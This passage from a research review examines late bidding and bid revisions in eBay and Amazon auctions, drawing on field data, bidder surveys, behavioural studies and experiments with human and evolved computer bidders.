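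The histories showed only each person's last bid, so someone who bid twice during the closing minutes could distort the calculation. Only 28 of the 240 Amazon auctions ran past their scheduled end, and at most 30 of the 935 Amazon bidders could be affected. Any error would make Amazon bidders appear to bid later than they did, so it can't explain why eBay bidders bid even later.

The gap between the sites was large:

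| Time left before the deadline | eBay auctions | Amazon auctions | eBay bidders | Amazon bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour or less | 68% | 23% | 20% | 7% |
| Ten minutes or less | 55% | 11% | 14% | 3% |
| Five minutes or less | 50% | 3% | 13% | 1% |
| A minute or less | 37% | 0.4% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Ten seconds or less | 12% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The columns for bidders show how many people placed their own last bid in that time, and the columns for auctions show how many auctions received their final bid in it. Half of eBay's auctions received a bid in the last five minutes, compared with 3% of Amazon's, although only about one in eight eBay bidders bid that late.

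Of the 240 eBay auctions, 132 received their final bid in the last ten minutes, and the winning bid came that late in 106 of them. In the other 26, a bidder who had entered a maximum earlier won without having to do anything more.

If habit and procrastination were equally common on both sites, the 3% of Amazon bidders who bid in the last ten minutes would be a fair estimate of their effect, and the remaining 11 percentage points on eBay would come from strategy. This is a strong assumption, and the calculation can't show which strategy bidders had in mind. A later section covers bidders' own accounts, which help identify it.

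On eBay, more experienced bidders, as measured by their feedback numbers, were more likely to bid in the last ten minutes, while on Amazon they were less likely to. The evidence for Amazon is weaker and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

### Bidders who chose their site

eBay and Amazon differed in more than their closing rules. Roth and Ockenfels found about ten times as many computer listings on eBay, and eBay's bidders had higher feedback numbers. Buyers and sellers also chose where to trade, and the theory gives some of them a reason to prefer one rule, such as an antiques dealer who can better hide what he knows on a site with a hard close. Because of this self-selection, part of the gap could reflect who used each site.

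Roth and Ockenfels's best reply is that more experienced bidders bid later on eBay but earlier on Amazon. If eBay's bidders were late only because they were more experienced, experienced bidders on Amazon should have been late too. This rules out the simplest version of the problem, but a different kind of sorting could still produce the same pattern. People who like sniping gain little from it on Amazon and may leave, while losing to a snipe drives some newcomers away from eBay. The experienced users left on each site would then be those its rule suited, even if nobody had learned anything.

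Even among eBay users, experience may reflect other differences between bidders. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) point out that frequent buyers may know more about the goods or have more free time to watch an auction end. Frequent buyers may also be more willing to pay for a sniping program and learn to use it.

Sellers on Yahoo's auction site could choose a hard close or a five-minute extension, which allowed a comparison within one marketplace. Roth and Ockenfels cite preliminary student research there that found a less clear effect on late bidding. But sellers had chosen the rule themselves, and the extension was half as long as Amazon's. Later laboratory experiments avoided the first problem by assigning people to a rule at random.

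### Whether the goods matter

The 1999–2000 records fit the prediction that experts wait in order to hide what they know. On eBay, 59% of antiques auctions received their last bid in the final five minutes, against 40% of computer auctions. On Amazon the figure was about 3% for both. (The conclusion of Roth and Ockenfels's 2002 article states the eBay result the wrong way round, but the figures in the article itself and the 2006 paper both show more late bidding for antiques.)

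The result did not recur in the October 2000 sample, where Ockenfels and Roth found no statistically significant difference in late bidding between antiques and computers. They suggest, but did not test, that experts may have left the ordinary antiques listings for a separate area eBay had meanwhile opened for leading auction houses and dealers.

A much larger set of records is also evidence against the prediction. For *The Timing of Bid Placement and Extent of Multiple Bidding*, Borle, Boatwright and Kadane collected records of 10,144 eBay auctions in 15 product categories between August 2001 and February 2002. They counted 55,852 bidders. That total is close to the number of auctions times the average number of bidders in each, so they apparently counted a person again for each auction entered. As in the October 2000 sample, most bidders bid only once (63%), and the average was about two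 bids. One bidder in ten bid four times or more.

Borle and colleagues ranked 15 product categories by the amount of late bidding and revision, after allowing for bidders' experience. Computer accessories (Dell monitors and HP printers) had the most late bidding. Collectible pottery, the category closest to antiques, had much less, and luxury wristwatches had the least. Hiding expertise can't be the main reason for these differences, because anyone can look up the price of a printer, whereas judging an old vase takes some knowledge.

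The ranking for revisions was quite different, with telescopes and microscopes attracting the most and golf balls the least. Earlier research had suggested that late bidding and revision might both be signs of common values. If so, categories with more late bidding should also tend to have more revision. Instead, the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.496), though with only 15 categories the correlation falls just short of statistical significance. Borle and colleagues conclude that using either habit as a gauge of common values is questionable.

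Records from eBay's German site show a similar pattern. In *Statistical Properties of Online Auctions*, Namazi and Schadschneider compared 173,315 auctions from March 2004, mostly of new goods with a known market price, with 52,373 auctions of websites, domain names and web projects, whose value can vary widely between buyers. Bids became more frequent toward the close in almost the same way in both sets, although the researchers had expected the timing to differ.

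There is still some support for the idea that experts wait. *Some evidence on late bidding in eBay auctions* (Wintr, 2008) found that experts were typically the last to bid and collectors often the first. Collectors have good reason not to risk a late bid, since the same item may not come up again for a long time. The study compares kinds of bidder rather than product categories, which is closer to what the theory is about. Experts may well wait when they are present but be too few to change the average for a whole category.

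Wintr's results also support the view that people snipe in response to incremental bidders. According to a Dutch summary from the National Bank of Belgium, *Enige duiding omtrent late biedingen bij eBay-veilingen* (2008), having a bidder who bid more than once cut the time between the last bid and the close by over 60%, other things being equal. The revisers may have caused some of this reduction themselves, since people who keep coming back are likely to be there near the end. But Wintr found no sign that bidders gained from waiting together in the hope that some bids would fail.

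### Where the findings on experience conflict

Ockenfels and Roth found in the October 2000 sample that experienced bidders revise less, and Borle and colleagues found the same in their 15 categories.

Studies disagree about how the timing of bids varies with experience. Ockenfels and Roth found that experienced eBay bidders were more likely to bid late, whereas Wintr found that people bid slightly earlier as they grew familiar with eBay's rules. Borle and colleagues found that experienced bidders were more active near the start and end of an auction and less active in between.

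In their estimates for luxury pens, a bidder with an experience score of about 400 had a 19.0% chance of placing her last bid in the final hour of a seven-day auction, compared with 14.5% for a bidder with a score of about 7. The more experienced bidder was also more likely to place her last bid in the first hour, at 2.7% compared with 1.1%.

The findings conflict partly because the studies analyzed bid timing differently. Ockenfels and Roth tested whether a bid arrived in the last ten minutes or at any earlier time, so their method could not detect a shift from the middle of the auction to the beginning. When Borle and colleagues assumed that experience could move bids in only one direction, their analysis showed experienced bidders bidding earlier, because the shift toward the start was stronger than the shift toward the end. Experienced bidders can therefore be more likely to snipe and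 still bid earlier on average.

Borle and colleagues timed each person's last bid in an auction. Since experienced buyers revise less, this alone would make them appear to bid earlier than novices. If a novice and an experienced buyer both bid on the first day and the novice revised on the fifth, the novice's bid would count as day five and the experienced buyer's as day one. Borle and colleagues report that including every bid did not substantially change their results, so the timing method is probably not the whole explanation.

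A single early bid and a single snipe both count as not revising, but they have opposite meanings for delegation. The early bidders in Borle and colleagues' data may include many buyers who used the proxy as eBay recommended. But the researchers analyzed timing and the number of bids separately, so their results do not show that the experienced people who bid early also bid only once.

### The lack of recent records

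Most of these records are more than twenty years old, and no public file of individual eBay bids from the past ten years appears to exist. The closest data come from the University of Regina in Canada, where researchers studying shill bidding copied records of eBay's iPhone 7 auctions between March and June 2017. Alzahrani and Sadaoui wrote in *Scraping and Preprocessing Commercial Auction Data for Fraud Classification* (2018) that they aimed to share the auction records, as did Elshaar and Sadaoui. The resulting public file, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Shill Bidding Dataset* (2020), appears to contain scores for each bidder's conduct in an auction but not the bids themselves.

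After cleaning, Alzahrani and Sadaoui had 15,145 records covering 6,321 cases of a person bidding in an auction, or about 2.4 bids per case. That is more than the 1.89 in October 2000, but it doesn't show that revising became more common, because they had dropped every auction with fewer than five bids, where people are most likely to have bid once. They also left out phones that sold for $100 or less.

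Alzahrani and Sadaoui treat a run of bids by the same person as a strong sign of shill bidding, on the grounds that normal users would not outbid themselves. Nearly a third of their cases scored high on this measure. But an honest buyer who keeps trying to beat a hidden maximum leaves the same kind of run, so a bid history can easily mislead. *A semi-parametric approach for estimating consumer valuation distributions using second price auctions* (2023), which uses eBay records of Xbox sales, describes many consecutive bids by one person as attempts to take the lead. To fit a model in which everyone bids once, its analysis keeps only each person's last bid, which removes the evidence that bidders revised their bids.

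Elshaar and Sadaoui also found a bid of $581 in the history of a January 2018 auction, entered in the early evening and followed more than four hours later by bids of $541 and $571 from somebody else. They attributed the lower, later bids to faults on eBay's site. Proxy bidding explains them without any fault, because a new bid has to beat only the displayed price, and the leader's maximum was hidden. The second bidder's two attempts were six seconds apart, which looks very much like incremental bidding against the software.

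Bid records have become harder to access since then. Elshaar and Sadaoui reported in 2019 that bidders' identities and histories had recently disappeared from eBay. Wojciechowska and Waterson's 2024 paper uses bids from 2010, when eBay already showed only the first and last characters of each username. The researchers had to use the number displayed beside the name to work out which bids came from the same person.

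The most recent figures on timing are from June 2014, when more than 40% of all bids and more than 60% of winning bids arrived in the last tenth of an auction's duration. Lim and Shemesh quote them from Hopenhayn and Saeedi. Bidding was still concentrated toward the end, but the last tenth of a seven-day auction is nearly 17 hours, so these figures don't measure how much of it was sniping.

eBay's move to a 60-second extension in 2026 could provide a better test than the old comparison with Amazon, since many of the same people will have bid on the same site under both rules. It would take complete bid histories from before and after the change, including the bids of people who later raised them.

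## Surveys and behavioural studies: why bidders step back in

A bid record shows that somebody raised a maximum, but not why. Roth and Ockenfels therefore sent a questionnaire to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an eBay auction, about half of them for computers and half for antiques. Only 20%, or roughly 74 people, replied.

### What late bidders said

Of those who answered, 91% said that bidding late was usually part of their plan from early on. Most of them wanted to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down, which is the strategic response to incremental bidders that theory predicts. About 10% of all respondents, experienced antiques buyers, said they waited to avoid sharing what they knew. One wrote that a known expert who bids early has "authenticated the item for free".

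Early in the auction, 88% of the late bidders surveyed had a clear idea of what they were willing to pay. They could have followed eBay's advice and given the software their limit on the first day, but they chose to wait until the end.

Waiting to bid was risky. About 86% of respondents had at least once started a late bid that failed to arrive before the close, and about 90% had sometimes missed the end of an auction because something else came up. The median respondent put each risk at 10%. If the two are independent, a bidder with those odds fails to place about 19% of planned late bids. Yet more than 90% of respondents never used sniping software, which would have let them bid late without being there.

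The survey is much less informative about people who revise their bids. Everyone in it had bid in the last minute, so the 91% can't be an estimate for bidders in general. Someone who entered $60 on Monday, raised it to $75 on Wednesday and then gave up could not have received the questionnaire for that auction. Respondents were also unusually experienced, with an average feedback number of 83, compared with 29 for all eBay bidders in the 1999–2000 records.

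Some respondents had probably revised their bids, since nearly half the late bidders in the October 2000 records had bid earlier in the same auction. But Roth and Ockenfels's article doesn't report those respondents' answers separately. Buyers who make a small bid on the first day and save their real one for the end can truthfully say they planned the late bid, but buyers who got carried away may also remember theirs as planned. Bidders who had a clear limit early on may not have kept to it, and some respondents said other people's bidding sometimes influenced them.

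### Three reasons for the same raise

The night before the camera auction closed, Carol raised her maximum from $100 to $120. Perhaps the camera had always been worth $120 to her, and she was correcting a round number she had typed without much thought. Or perhaps she had discovered during the week that the camera takes lenses she already owns, which raised its value to her to $120.

The camera may also still have been worth $100 to her, and she couldn't bear to lose it. In that case, raising her bid was a mistake, but it would cost her money only if a rival pushed the price she paid above $100. Winning at $111 would leave her $11 worse off than losing.

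A researcher can't use a bid history alone to tell these cases apart, because it shows neither the most Carol was willing to pay before the bidding began nor what the camera was worth to her some time after it ended. If she would have paid $120 from the start, she corrected a bad limit. If her valuation rose and stayed higher, she changed her mind about what the camera was worth. If it rose but soon fell back to $100, she made a mistake.

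### Mistaking eBay for an ordinary auction

In an ordinary rising-price auction, the winner pays what she bid. Someone who thinks eBay works this way has good reason to bid incrementally.

Fewer than 10% of the respondents (at most seven people) seemed to be unaware of proxy bidding, and most of those had a feedback number of zero. The share among all bidders was probably higher, because more than a quarter of the eBay bidders in the 1999–2000 records had a feedback number of zero. More experienced respondents believed that beginners behaved this way. One complained that new buyers were "particularly aggressive in making sure they are listed as high bidder", although a beginner might do that out of excitement rather than confusion.

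If bidders return because they were confused, their new bids correct a badly set limit. Suppose Ben was willing to pay $85 but bid in small steps because he thought he would have to pay whatever he entered. His later bids only bring the software's limit closer to the $85 he was already willing to pay.

The natural test is to explain the system properly and see whether people stop revising their bids. Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu (2022) did something close to this with 180 students in Barcelona in *Shill Bidding and Information in eBay Auctions*. The students had to pass a comprehension test and play two practice rounds before bidding for money. Even so, only 27.2% of buyers bid just once in the auctions where, in theory, they had no reason to hold back.

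Understanding the rules is evidently not enough to stop people from revising their bids. But revising was very easy in the laboratory, where each auction lasted one minute and the buyers sat at the screen with nothing else to do. Revising a bid on eBay means remembering to check the auction days later, and most bidders in the October 2000 records bid only once.

### Learning from other people's bids

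An amateur who raises her maximum on a coin after seeing a dealer's bid has learned something that changed how much she values the coin. She is not making a mistake or correcting a careless limit.

It is hard to establish how often this happens. In a 2000 working paper, Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu concluded that common values caused the late bidding they saw. In the same year, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied auctions of a different kind of good and attributed late bidding to the excitement of competition. Roth and Ockenfels point out that each pair studied a single commodity under a single set of rules. With so little variation, the same late bids can fit either explanation, and neither conclusion is directly about bid revisions.

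Other evidence suggests that many bidders start without a firm limit. In *Minimum Prices and Product Valuations in Auctions*, Häubl and Popkowski Leszczyc (2003) argue that few people come to internet auctions with rigid ideas of what an item is worth. A seller's minimum price gives them a first indication, and it tends to raise both the value they assign to the item and the final price. On the first day of an auction, such bidders don't yet have the maximum that eBay advises them to enter.

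However, a seller's minimum may be a poor guide to quality, and bidders can also see information where there is none. eBay's search results prominently show the number of bids, and the psychologists Uri Simonsohn and Dan Ariely found that auctions with more bids attracted still more. But an auction that opens at 99 cents collects more bids on its way to $7 than one that opens at $6, whatever the quality of the item. A buyer who pays more because an auction has more bids is making a mistake, though she feels she has learned something about the item.

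Podwol and Schneider (2011), in *Testing for Nonstandard Behavior in Auctions in the Presence of Unobserved Demand*, suspected that the field evidence for these effects was unreliable. Sellers set starting prices partly according to the demand they expect, so a difference in bidding may reflect demand rather than the starting price. Some earlier studies had found that higher starting prices raised final prices, others that they lowered them, and one that they made no difference.

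In the summer of 2007, Podwol and Schneider sold 420 new movie DVDs on eBay in matched pairs. The two auctions in a pair ran for the same three days with the same wording, but one opened at 99 cents and the other at an average of just under $7. By the time its price reached the other auction's starting price, the 99-cent auction had attracted an average of 4.8 bidders and 7.6 bids. After that, it didn't attract more bids than the other auction at any given price, though it should have if bidders took a long list of bids as a sign of quality. Where both auctions passed the higher starting price, they ended at about the same price on average.

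If bidders are learning from their rivals, their reactions should depend on who is bidding. The amateur would raise her maximum after a bid from a recognized dealer but not after one from another amateur, whereas someone who only counts bids would react to both the same way. Bidders have little to learn from rivals about a shrink-wrapped DVD, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people bid on antiques.

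### A feeling of ownership

Someone who has led an auction for five days may begin to think of the item as hers. Losing the lead then feels like having something taken away, and she pays more to keep it. James Heyman, Yesim Orhun and Dan Ariely called this the quasi-endowment effect, after the endowment effect, the tendency of owners to value a thing more because they own it. Podwol and Schneider quote them as expecting the feeling to grow with the time a bidder spends in an auction, and especially with the time spent in the lead.

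If they are right, eBay's old advice to set a maximum and leave it alone can backfire. A buyer who enters a high maximum on the first day may lead for nearly a week, longer than almost anyone else, which would make her the most likely to change it.

Podwol and Schneider's DVD auctions also test this idea. Bidders in the auctions that opened at 99 cents had typically been involved for longer by the time the price reached the other auction's starting point, and the eventual winners had spent longer in the lead. A growing sense of ownership should have pushed prices in those auctions higher, as should escalation of commitment, in which people keep bidding to justify the time they have already spent. But prices were equal in both kinds of auction, and so were the chances of a further bid, which is evidence against both explanations.

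When Podwol and Schneider compared all their auctions without matching the pairs, a low starting price seemed to strongly affect whether another bid arrived. Within matched pairs, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They then reproduced the effects reported in earlier studies using records of 1,920 ordinary eBay auctions, but those effects also disappeared when they controlled better for demand.

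DVDs are cheap and easy to replace, so a bidder is less likely to grow attached to one than to a rare guitar. Podwol and Schneider also measured bids and prices rather than feelings, so they could have missed an effect that was small or limited to a few bidders. They caution that limited evidence of unusual behavior does not prove that bidders are rational.

Raising a bid out of a sense of ownership is a mistake if the feeling fades after the sale. If Carol would refuse $115 for the camera a month later, her time in the lead changed what it was worth to her. If she would gladly sell it for $100, the feeling was temporary and she should have ignored it. An experiment could randomly assign some bidders to a longer time in the lead, keep the competition the same, and ask bidders for their valuations a few weeks later.

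### Competitive arousal

In 2005, Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan proposed an explanation based more on emotion, the competitive arousal model. As Adam, Ku and Lux (2019) describe it in *Auction Fever*, the model holds that auction features such as rivalry and time pressure excite bidders, and that this excitement impairs careful decisions. *When Winning Is Everything*, a CBS News summary of a later article by Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan, lists an audience as another driver. People bidding from home mostly have no audience.

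The idea grew out of a charity auction that Ku (2000) describes in *Auctions and Auction Fever*. Chicago displayed fiberglass cows on its streets in the summer of 1999 and then auctioned them. The 75 cows in the internet auction sold for an average of $18,051, compared with the auctioneers' average estimate of $3,217. The 65 cows in the live auction sold for an average of $32,300, compared with an average estimate of $4,081.

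These prices are weak evidence, because the money went to charity and there was no established market for fiberglass cows. Malhotra and Murnighan's evidence on limits is more useful. Ku reports that bidders were more likely to exceed their limits near the end, when only a few rivals remained. The researchers also found some support for the escalation of commitment model, which predicts that people who have invested more time will be more willing to exceed their limits.

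But an auction's closing minutes are also when bidders discover that they set a limit carelessly. Jeff, the amplifier buyer in Rasmusen's story, had no reason to question his limit until the price passed it. He would have been right to bid again if he had managed to, even though he would have exceeded his stated limit near the end of the auction and against strong competition.

Ku also describes how Murnighan auctioned a $20 bill to a class of executives for $2,000. The second-highest bidder had to pay too, so an executive who had bid $19 against another's $20 would lose $19 by stopping but only $1 by winning at $21. Both bidders kept facing this kind of choice as the price rose. Losers on eBay pay nothing, so they don't face the same trap, and a bidder who has lost the lead has invested only time and pride.

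In the most relevant experiment, reported in *The desire to win*, Malhotra (2010) changed the wording of the e-mail alerts that bring online bidders back after someone outbids them. Wording that emphasized the desire to win led to more bids, but only when rivalry and time pressure coincided. Learning can't explain this, because the new wording contained no information about the item.

An extra bid is not necessarily excessive, though. The e-mail might have prompted somebody like Ben, who had entered $61 but was always willing to pay $85. Malhotra also ran a laboratory study in which the desire to win explained the effect of rivalry and time pressure on overbidding. Together the two studies are fairly good evidence that excitement brings some people back and can lead them to pay too much, but they don't show how many of eBay's revisions excitement accounts for.

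Arousal can raise a first bid as well. Adam and colleagues had students at a German university spend ten minutes matching symbols. One group worked under time pressure and competed for pay while energizing music played, and the other had easier puzzles, more time and spa music. Both groups then made sealed bids for jars of coins worth €2.37 and €11.85. Among the 118 students with usable heart recordings, the excited group bid about half a standard deviation more. Final prices were €0.46 and €0.96 higher, or 19% and 8% of what the jars held, although this difference was only marginally significant. In a further experiment, people did not notice the effect.

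Nobody in that experiment could bid twice, so an excited buyer might enter too high a maximum on the first day and never revise it. In a bid record, that buyer would appear to be using the software as intended. eBay's one-way rule makes a maximum that is too high harder to correct than one that is too low.

Podwol and Schneider's results don't count against this form of competitive arousal. They note that the effect, as Ku and her colleagues described it, doesn't grow as the number of bidders rises above two. Auctions of items with a printed price provide better evidence of error. Adam and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Jones in which 41.1% of eBay auctions for Amazon gift certificates ended above face value. Those winners almost certainly paid too much, but we can't tell from the figure alone whether excitement was the cause, or whether they had raised an earlier maximum.

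If bidders raised their maximum out of excitement, they should regret it once calm. A site could test this by letting a random group of bidders lower their maximum an hour after raising it. Bidders who had raised it to correct a bad limit, or because they had learned something, would leave the new maximum in place.

### Distrust of a stored maximum

Some bidders may hold back because they don't trust what will happen to the maximum they enter. If it sits in eBay's system for a week, a dishonest seller has time to place shill bids against it. In the camera auction, that could have cost Carol up to $14. A buyer who bids in the last seconds runs much less risk, because a shill has no time to react.

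Engelberg and Williams (2009), in *eBay's proxy bidding*, argue that the proxy system makes one form of shill bidding "unnecessarily effective", partly because other people's bids are predictable. At its most successful, this strategy makes the winner pay her full maximum. They estimate that 1.39% of all eBay bids came from sellers or their accomplices using it. The October 2000 records average about eight bids per auction, which would mean about one such bid for every nine auctions. The share of auctions affected would be smaller if a shill usually bids more than once.

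The buyer's software also belongs to a company that earns more when prices are higher. In Engelberg and Williams's model, eBay's profits are higher with shill bidding than without it. Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu see the same conflict of interest, because eBay charges a percentage of the final price, but they note that users who feel unprotected can move to another site. eBay forbids shill bidding and has said that it spends time and money detecting it. Some users object to the design itself. Techdirt's *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against eBay* (2012) reported a lawsuit over the way eBay's automatic bidding had always worked, a design the article considered clever rather than unfair.

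A distrustful buyer might deliberately enter $60 when her limit is $100, planning to raise it later. When she does, she isn't correcting a careless limit or responding to a change in the item's value to her. But the plan protects her only if she waits until the end to raise her bid. If she comes back every time someone outbids her, a patient shill can still lead her up to $100. Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu cite theoretical work finding that sniping is an equilibrium response to shill bidding. In a single auction with private values, the threat of shill bidding gives her a reason to bid later but not to change her final maximum.

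Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu tested how people respond to the threat of shill bidding. In each of 20 rounds, four buyers and a seller took part in two consecutive auctions for identical items. Each buyer had a fixed value between 0 and 100 units and could win only one item. In some groups, the seller could place shill bids, but only in the second auction.

When sellers could bid in the second auction, they did so roughly three-quarters of the time, and prices there were about 27% higher. Prices in the first auction were also about 17% higher, even though only genuine buyers took part, because buyers were trying to win early and avoid the second auction.

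Some of this was sensible. As with Wang's two radios, buyers should hold back in the first auction. With four buyers and no shill bidding, theory recommends a bid of two-thirds of one's value. If a buyer with value v expects a shill bid of s in the second auction, and v is greater than s, the recommended bid becomes

2v/3 + s³/(3v²).

For a buyer with a value of 60, the recommended bid is 40 without shill bidding. When sellers had not seen the earlier bids, their shill bids averaged 27, counting sellers who placed none as zero. That average would justify a bid of about 42, but buyers in those groups bid about 49, as though they expected a shill bid of about 46. Their distrust therefore led them to bid about 7 more than the sellers' conduct justified, and honest sellers in the first auction would have profited from it.

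Distrust can also lower bids. Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu cite an experiment by McCannon and Minuci in which buyers facing possible shill bidding bid less, partly because of how much they trusted others. The difference may come from the second item, since a buyer with only one auction can't avoid a shill by winning an earlier one.

Distrust did not make the Barcelona buyers revise their bids more. In the second auction, 26.1% of buyers bid only once when shill bidding was impossible, compared with 27.1% and 28.4% in the two versions that allowed it. There was weak evidence that distrust affected timing. Among buyers who bid once, 60.7% waited until the last ten seconds when the seller had seen the bids from the first auction, compared with 51.6% when the seller had not.

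## Experiments on ending rules with human and artificial bidders

In *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) randomly assigned 180 participants to different closing rules. This removed the self-selection that complicates comparisons of eBay with Amazon. Other researchers have since run similar auctions with evolving computer programs and with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

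### Four auctions that differ only in how they end

The participants sat at networked computers in 30 groups of six. In each round, the software paired them at random within their group, and each pair competed for an imaginary item. Each bidder learned her own value for the item, which was equally likely to be any amount between $6 and $10. The winner received her value minus the price, paid in cash. Bidding opened at $1, and the increment was 25 cents. Everyone played 20 rounds, but a matching error spoiled the last two in one condition, so the analysis covers the first 18.

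Ariely and colleagues replaced the clock with stages so that typing speed could not matter. In the early stage, bidders could bid in one period after another, and the stage ended only when a period passed without a bid. There was therefore always time to respond to an early bid. Then came a late stage with a single chance to bid. The conditions were:

- **Soft close (8 groups):** a late bid had an 80% chance of arriving, and if it arrived, the auction went back to the early stage.
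- **Risky hard close (8 groups):** a late bid had an 80% chance of arriving, and then the auction ended.
- **Safe hard close (8 groups):** every late bid arrived, and then the auction ended.
- **Sealed bid (6 groups):** there was no early stage, and each bidder made one bid without seeing the other's.

Proxy bidding in the experiments worked as it did on the real sites, but every bidder knew exactly what the item was worth to her, so nobody could hide expertise, learn from a rival's bid or put off working out her own value. The only strategic reasons for late bidding that remained from the theory section were replying to an incremental bidder and tacit collusion, in which each bidder waits, hoping the other's bid will fail.

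### What changed with practice

At first the closing rule hardly mattered. About 40% of bidders placed a late bid in each of the three conditions that had an early stage. By round 18 the conditions were far apart:

| | Soft close | Risky hard close | Safe hard close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders placing a late bid, round 18 | about 10% | about 50% | about 80% |
| Price after the early stage, as a share of the final price, once bidders had practice | over 90% | about 70% | under 50% |
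| Final bids within 25 cents of the bidder's value, round 18 | 40% | 73% | 63% |

In the field records, a similar gap between experienced bidders on the two sites could have arisen because different kinds of bidders stayed on each. Participants in the laboratory could not leave, so they must have learned to respond to the rule. The experiment shows that a difference in closing rules alone can produce the gap, though other differences between the sites may have added to it.

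Over the 18 rounds, the average number of bids per bidder in an auction fell from 4.5 to 2.5, with no detectable difference between the three conditions. The decline came from the early stage, so under a hard close, late bids were replacing early ones. At the end, people were still bidding two or three times per auction, although they knew their exact value and could have entered it once. Learning about the item therefore can't explain those revisions.

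### Why safe late bids attracted more snipers

Ariely and colleagues ran two versions of the hard close because risk should have opposite effects under the two remaining motives. Suppose Kim values the item at $8 and Leo at $7.

If Leo bids incrementally, he opens at $1. When Kim enters $8 early, he climbs to $7, and she wins at $7.25 and gains 75 cents. When she waits for the late stage, he is still at $1, so she wins at $1.25 and gains $6.75. If only 80% of late bids arrive, her average gain from waiting falls to $5.40, which is still more than the 75 cents from bidding early, so she should wait either way.

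Suppose that Kim and Leo collude, and each waits until the late stage to bid their full value. If 80% of late bids arrive, Kim expects to gain $1.60 instead of the 75 cents she would gain from an early contest, and Leo expects to gain 96 cents instead of nothing. If every late bid arrives, Kim gains 75 cents and Leo gains nothing, the same as in an early contest, so neither benefits from waiting.

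Late bidding should be more common when it is risky if bidders are colluding, and more common when it is safe if they are responding to incremental bidders. Participants bid late more often when it was safe. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance over all 18 rounds (p = 0.058) but was clear in the last nine, after participants had some practice.

Two other results point to incremental bidding. People made more early bids when their opponents did, so early bids tended to start bidding wars. Under both versions of the hard close, people who made more early bids also earned less, though the correlation was weak (−0.17 in the safe version and −0.11 in the risky one). Under the soft close, there was no significant correlation.

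In the safe condition, however, participants had to stay until the end anyway and their late bids couldn't fail, so some may have waited just because waiting had no downside. Ariely and colleagues conclude that late bidding in response to incremental bidders was strongly present, but they did not try to measure how much of the sniping each motive caused.

The experiment also suggests that a leader who raises her own bid may have planned to do so from the start. Leaders rarely raised their own bids in the early stage, but under a hard close they bid in the late stage almost as often as the people who were behind. A participant might take the lead with $2 and then, as planned, raise her maximum to $8 at the last moment. In an eBay bid history, her bids would look much like Carol's in the camera auction.

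### How much bidders told the software

Final bids rose toward bidders' values with practice. In the three conditions with an early stage, fewer than 10% of participants bid more than the item was worth to them, so there was little sign that excitement pushed people past their limits. The stakes were only a few dollars, though, and nobody could grow attached to an imaginary item.

The median final bid reached the bidder's full value under both versions of the hard close but stayed below it under the soft close. Ariely and colleagues suggest that incremental bidders in a hard-close auction sometimes lose to a late bid at a price they would have been willing to beat, and learn to bid higher. Under a soft close, they can always respond to a late bid, so they lose nothing by holding back. A bidder who has passed her rival's value also has no reason to keep bidding up to her own.

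eBay advised bidders to enter their full limit early, but people did not use proxy bidding this way under either ending rule. With a soft close, they did their serious bidding early but often entered less than their limit. They entered nearly their full limit under a hard close, but usually too late for the software to bid for them.

The sealed-bid auctions show that beginners benefit from being able to revise their bids. For about the first seven rounds, sealed bids were well below the final bids in the other conditions. Someone who bids low in the hope of winning cheaply can see during an open auction that her bid is too low and raise it, but in a sealed auction she finds out only after losing.

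### Revenue, efficiency and a warning

Ariely and colleagues measured efficiency by how often the bidder with the higher value won. Efficiency and revenue were both slightly higher with the soft close than with the other formats, and both were lowest with the sealed bid. The differences were statistically significant only at the 6% level in one-sided tests.

Across all rounds, the two versions of the hard close did about equally well. In the last nine rounds, when sniping was most common, the higher-value bidder won 98% of the safe auctions but 88% of the risky ones. Median revenue was $6.73 in the safe auctions and $6.62 in the risky ones.

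Ariely and colleagues urge "great caution" about applying these results to real sites. The loss from sniping depends on how many late bids fail. They set that figure at 20%, but esnipe.com reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000. The loss also shrinks as the number of bidders grows, and the experiment had only two per auction. It kept that number fixed, whereas on the internet, a rule that leaves buyers with more profit may attract more of them and push prices back up. The results on timing are safer to generalize, because people also bid late on eBay, even though waiting until the end takes some effort there.

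### Strategies that evolved by computer

Duffy and Ünver (2007), in *Internet Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents*, replaced human bidders with very simple programs. The programs had no beliefs about their rivals and no knowledge of eBay, so they could learn to respond to a closing rule only if doing so earned them more.

Each auction had eight periods, and bids in the last one had a 90% chance of arriving. A bidding plan specified when a program would bid one-third, two-thirds and all of its value. Every program had two plans and a rule for switching between them based on whether a rival had bid late in the previous auction. Programs faced the same opponents for 20 auctions in a row.

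After 300 of these blocks, a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, produced the next generation. It copied the six most profitable of the 30 programs and made 24 new ones by splicing pairs together, favoring the profitable ones. It also made occasional random changes. Duffy and Ünver ran this process 20 times for each condition, with 4,000 generations in each run.

With two bidders per auction, 58% of the evolved programs bid late under a hard close and 9% under a soft close. The gap narrowed quickly as they added bidders:

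| Bidders per auction | Late bidding, hard close | Late bidding, soft close |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 9% |
| 3 | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The programs were colluding, although this result looks like the human one. In two-bidder hard-close auctions, the most common type of program bid late for as long as its rival did, and switched to early bidding when the rival did not. When programs met for only one auction at a time, late bidding under a hard close fell to about 1%. When Duffy and Ünver made late bids perfectly reliable, late bidding fell from 58% to 26%, whereas people had bid late more often when it was safe.

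The simulations resembled people on this point only when Duffy and Ünver added a naive rival that never learned. Whenever it was behind, this rival bid the smallest of its three permitted amounts that matched or beat the current price. In single hard-close auctions between one adaptive program and one naive bidder, close to 80% of the adaptive programs bid late when 80% of late bids arrived, and close to 85% did when all late bids arrived. Adding incremental bidders was therefore enough to reverse the effect of risk, which supports Ariely and colleagues' interpretation of their data.

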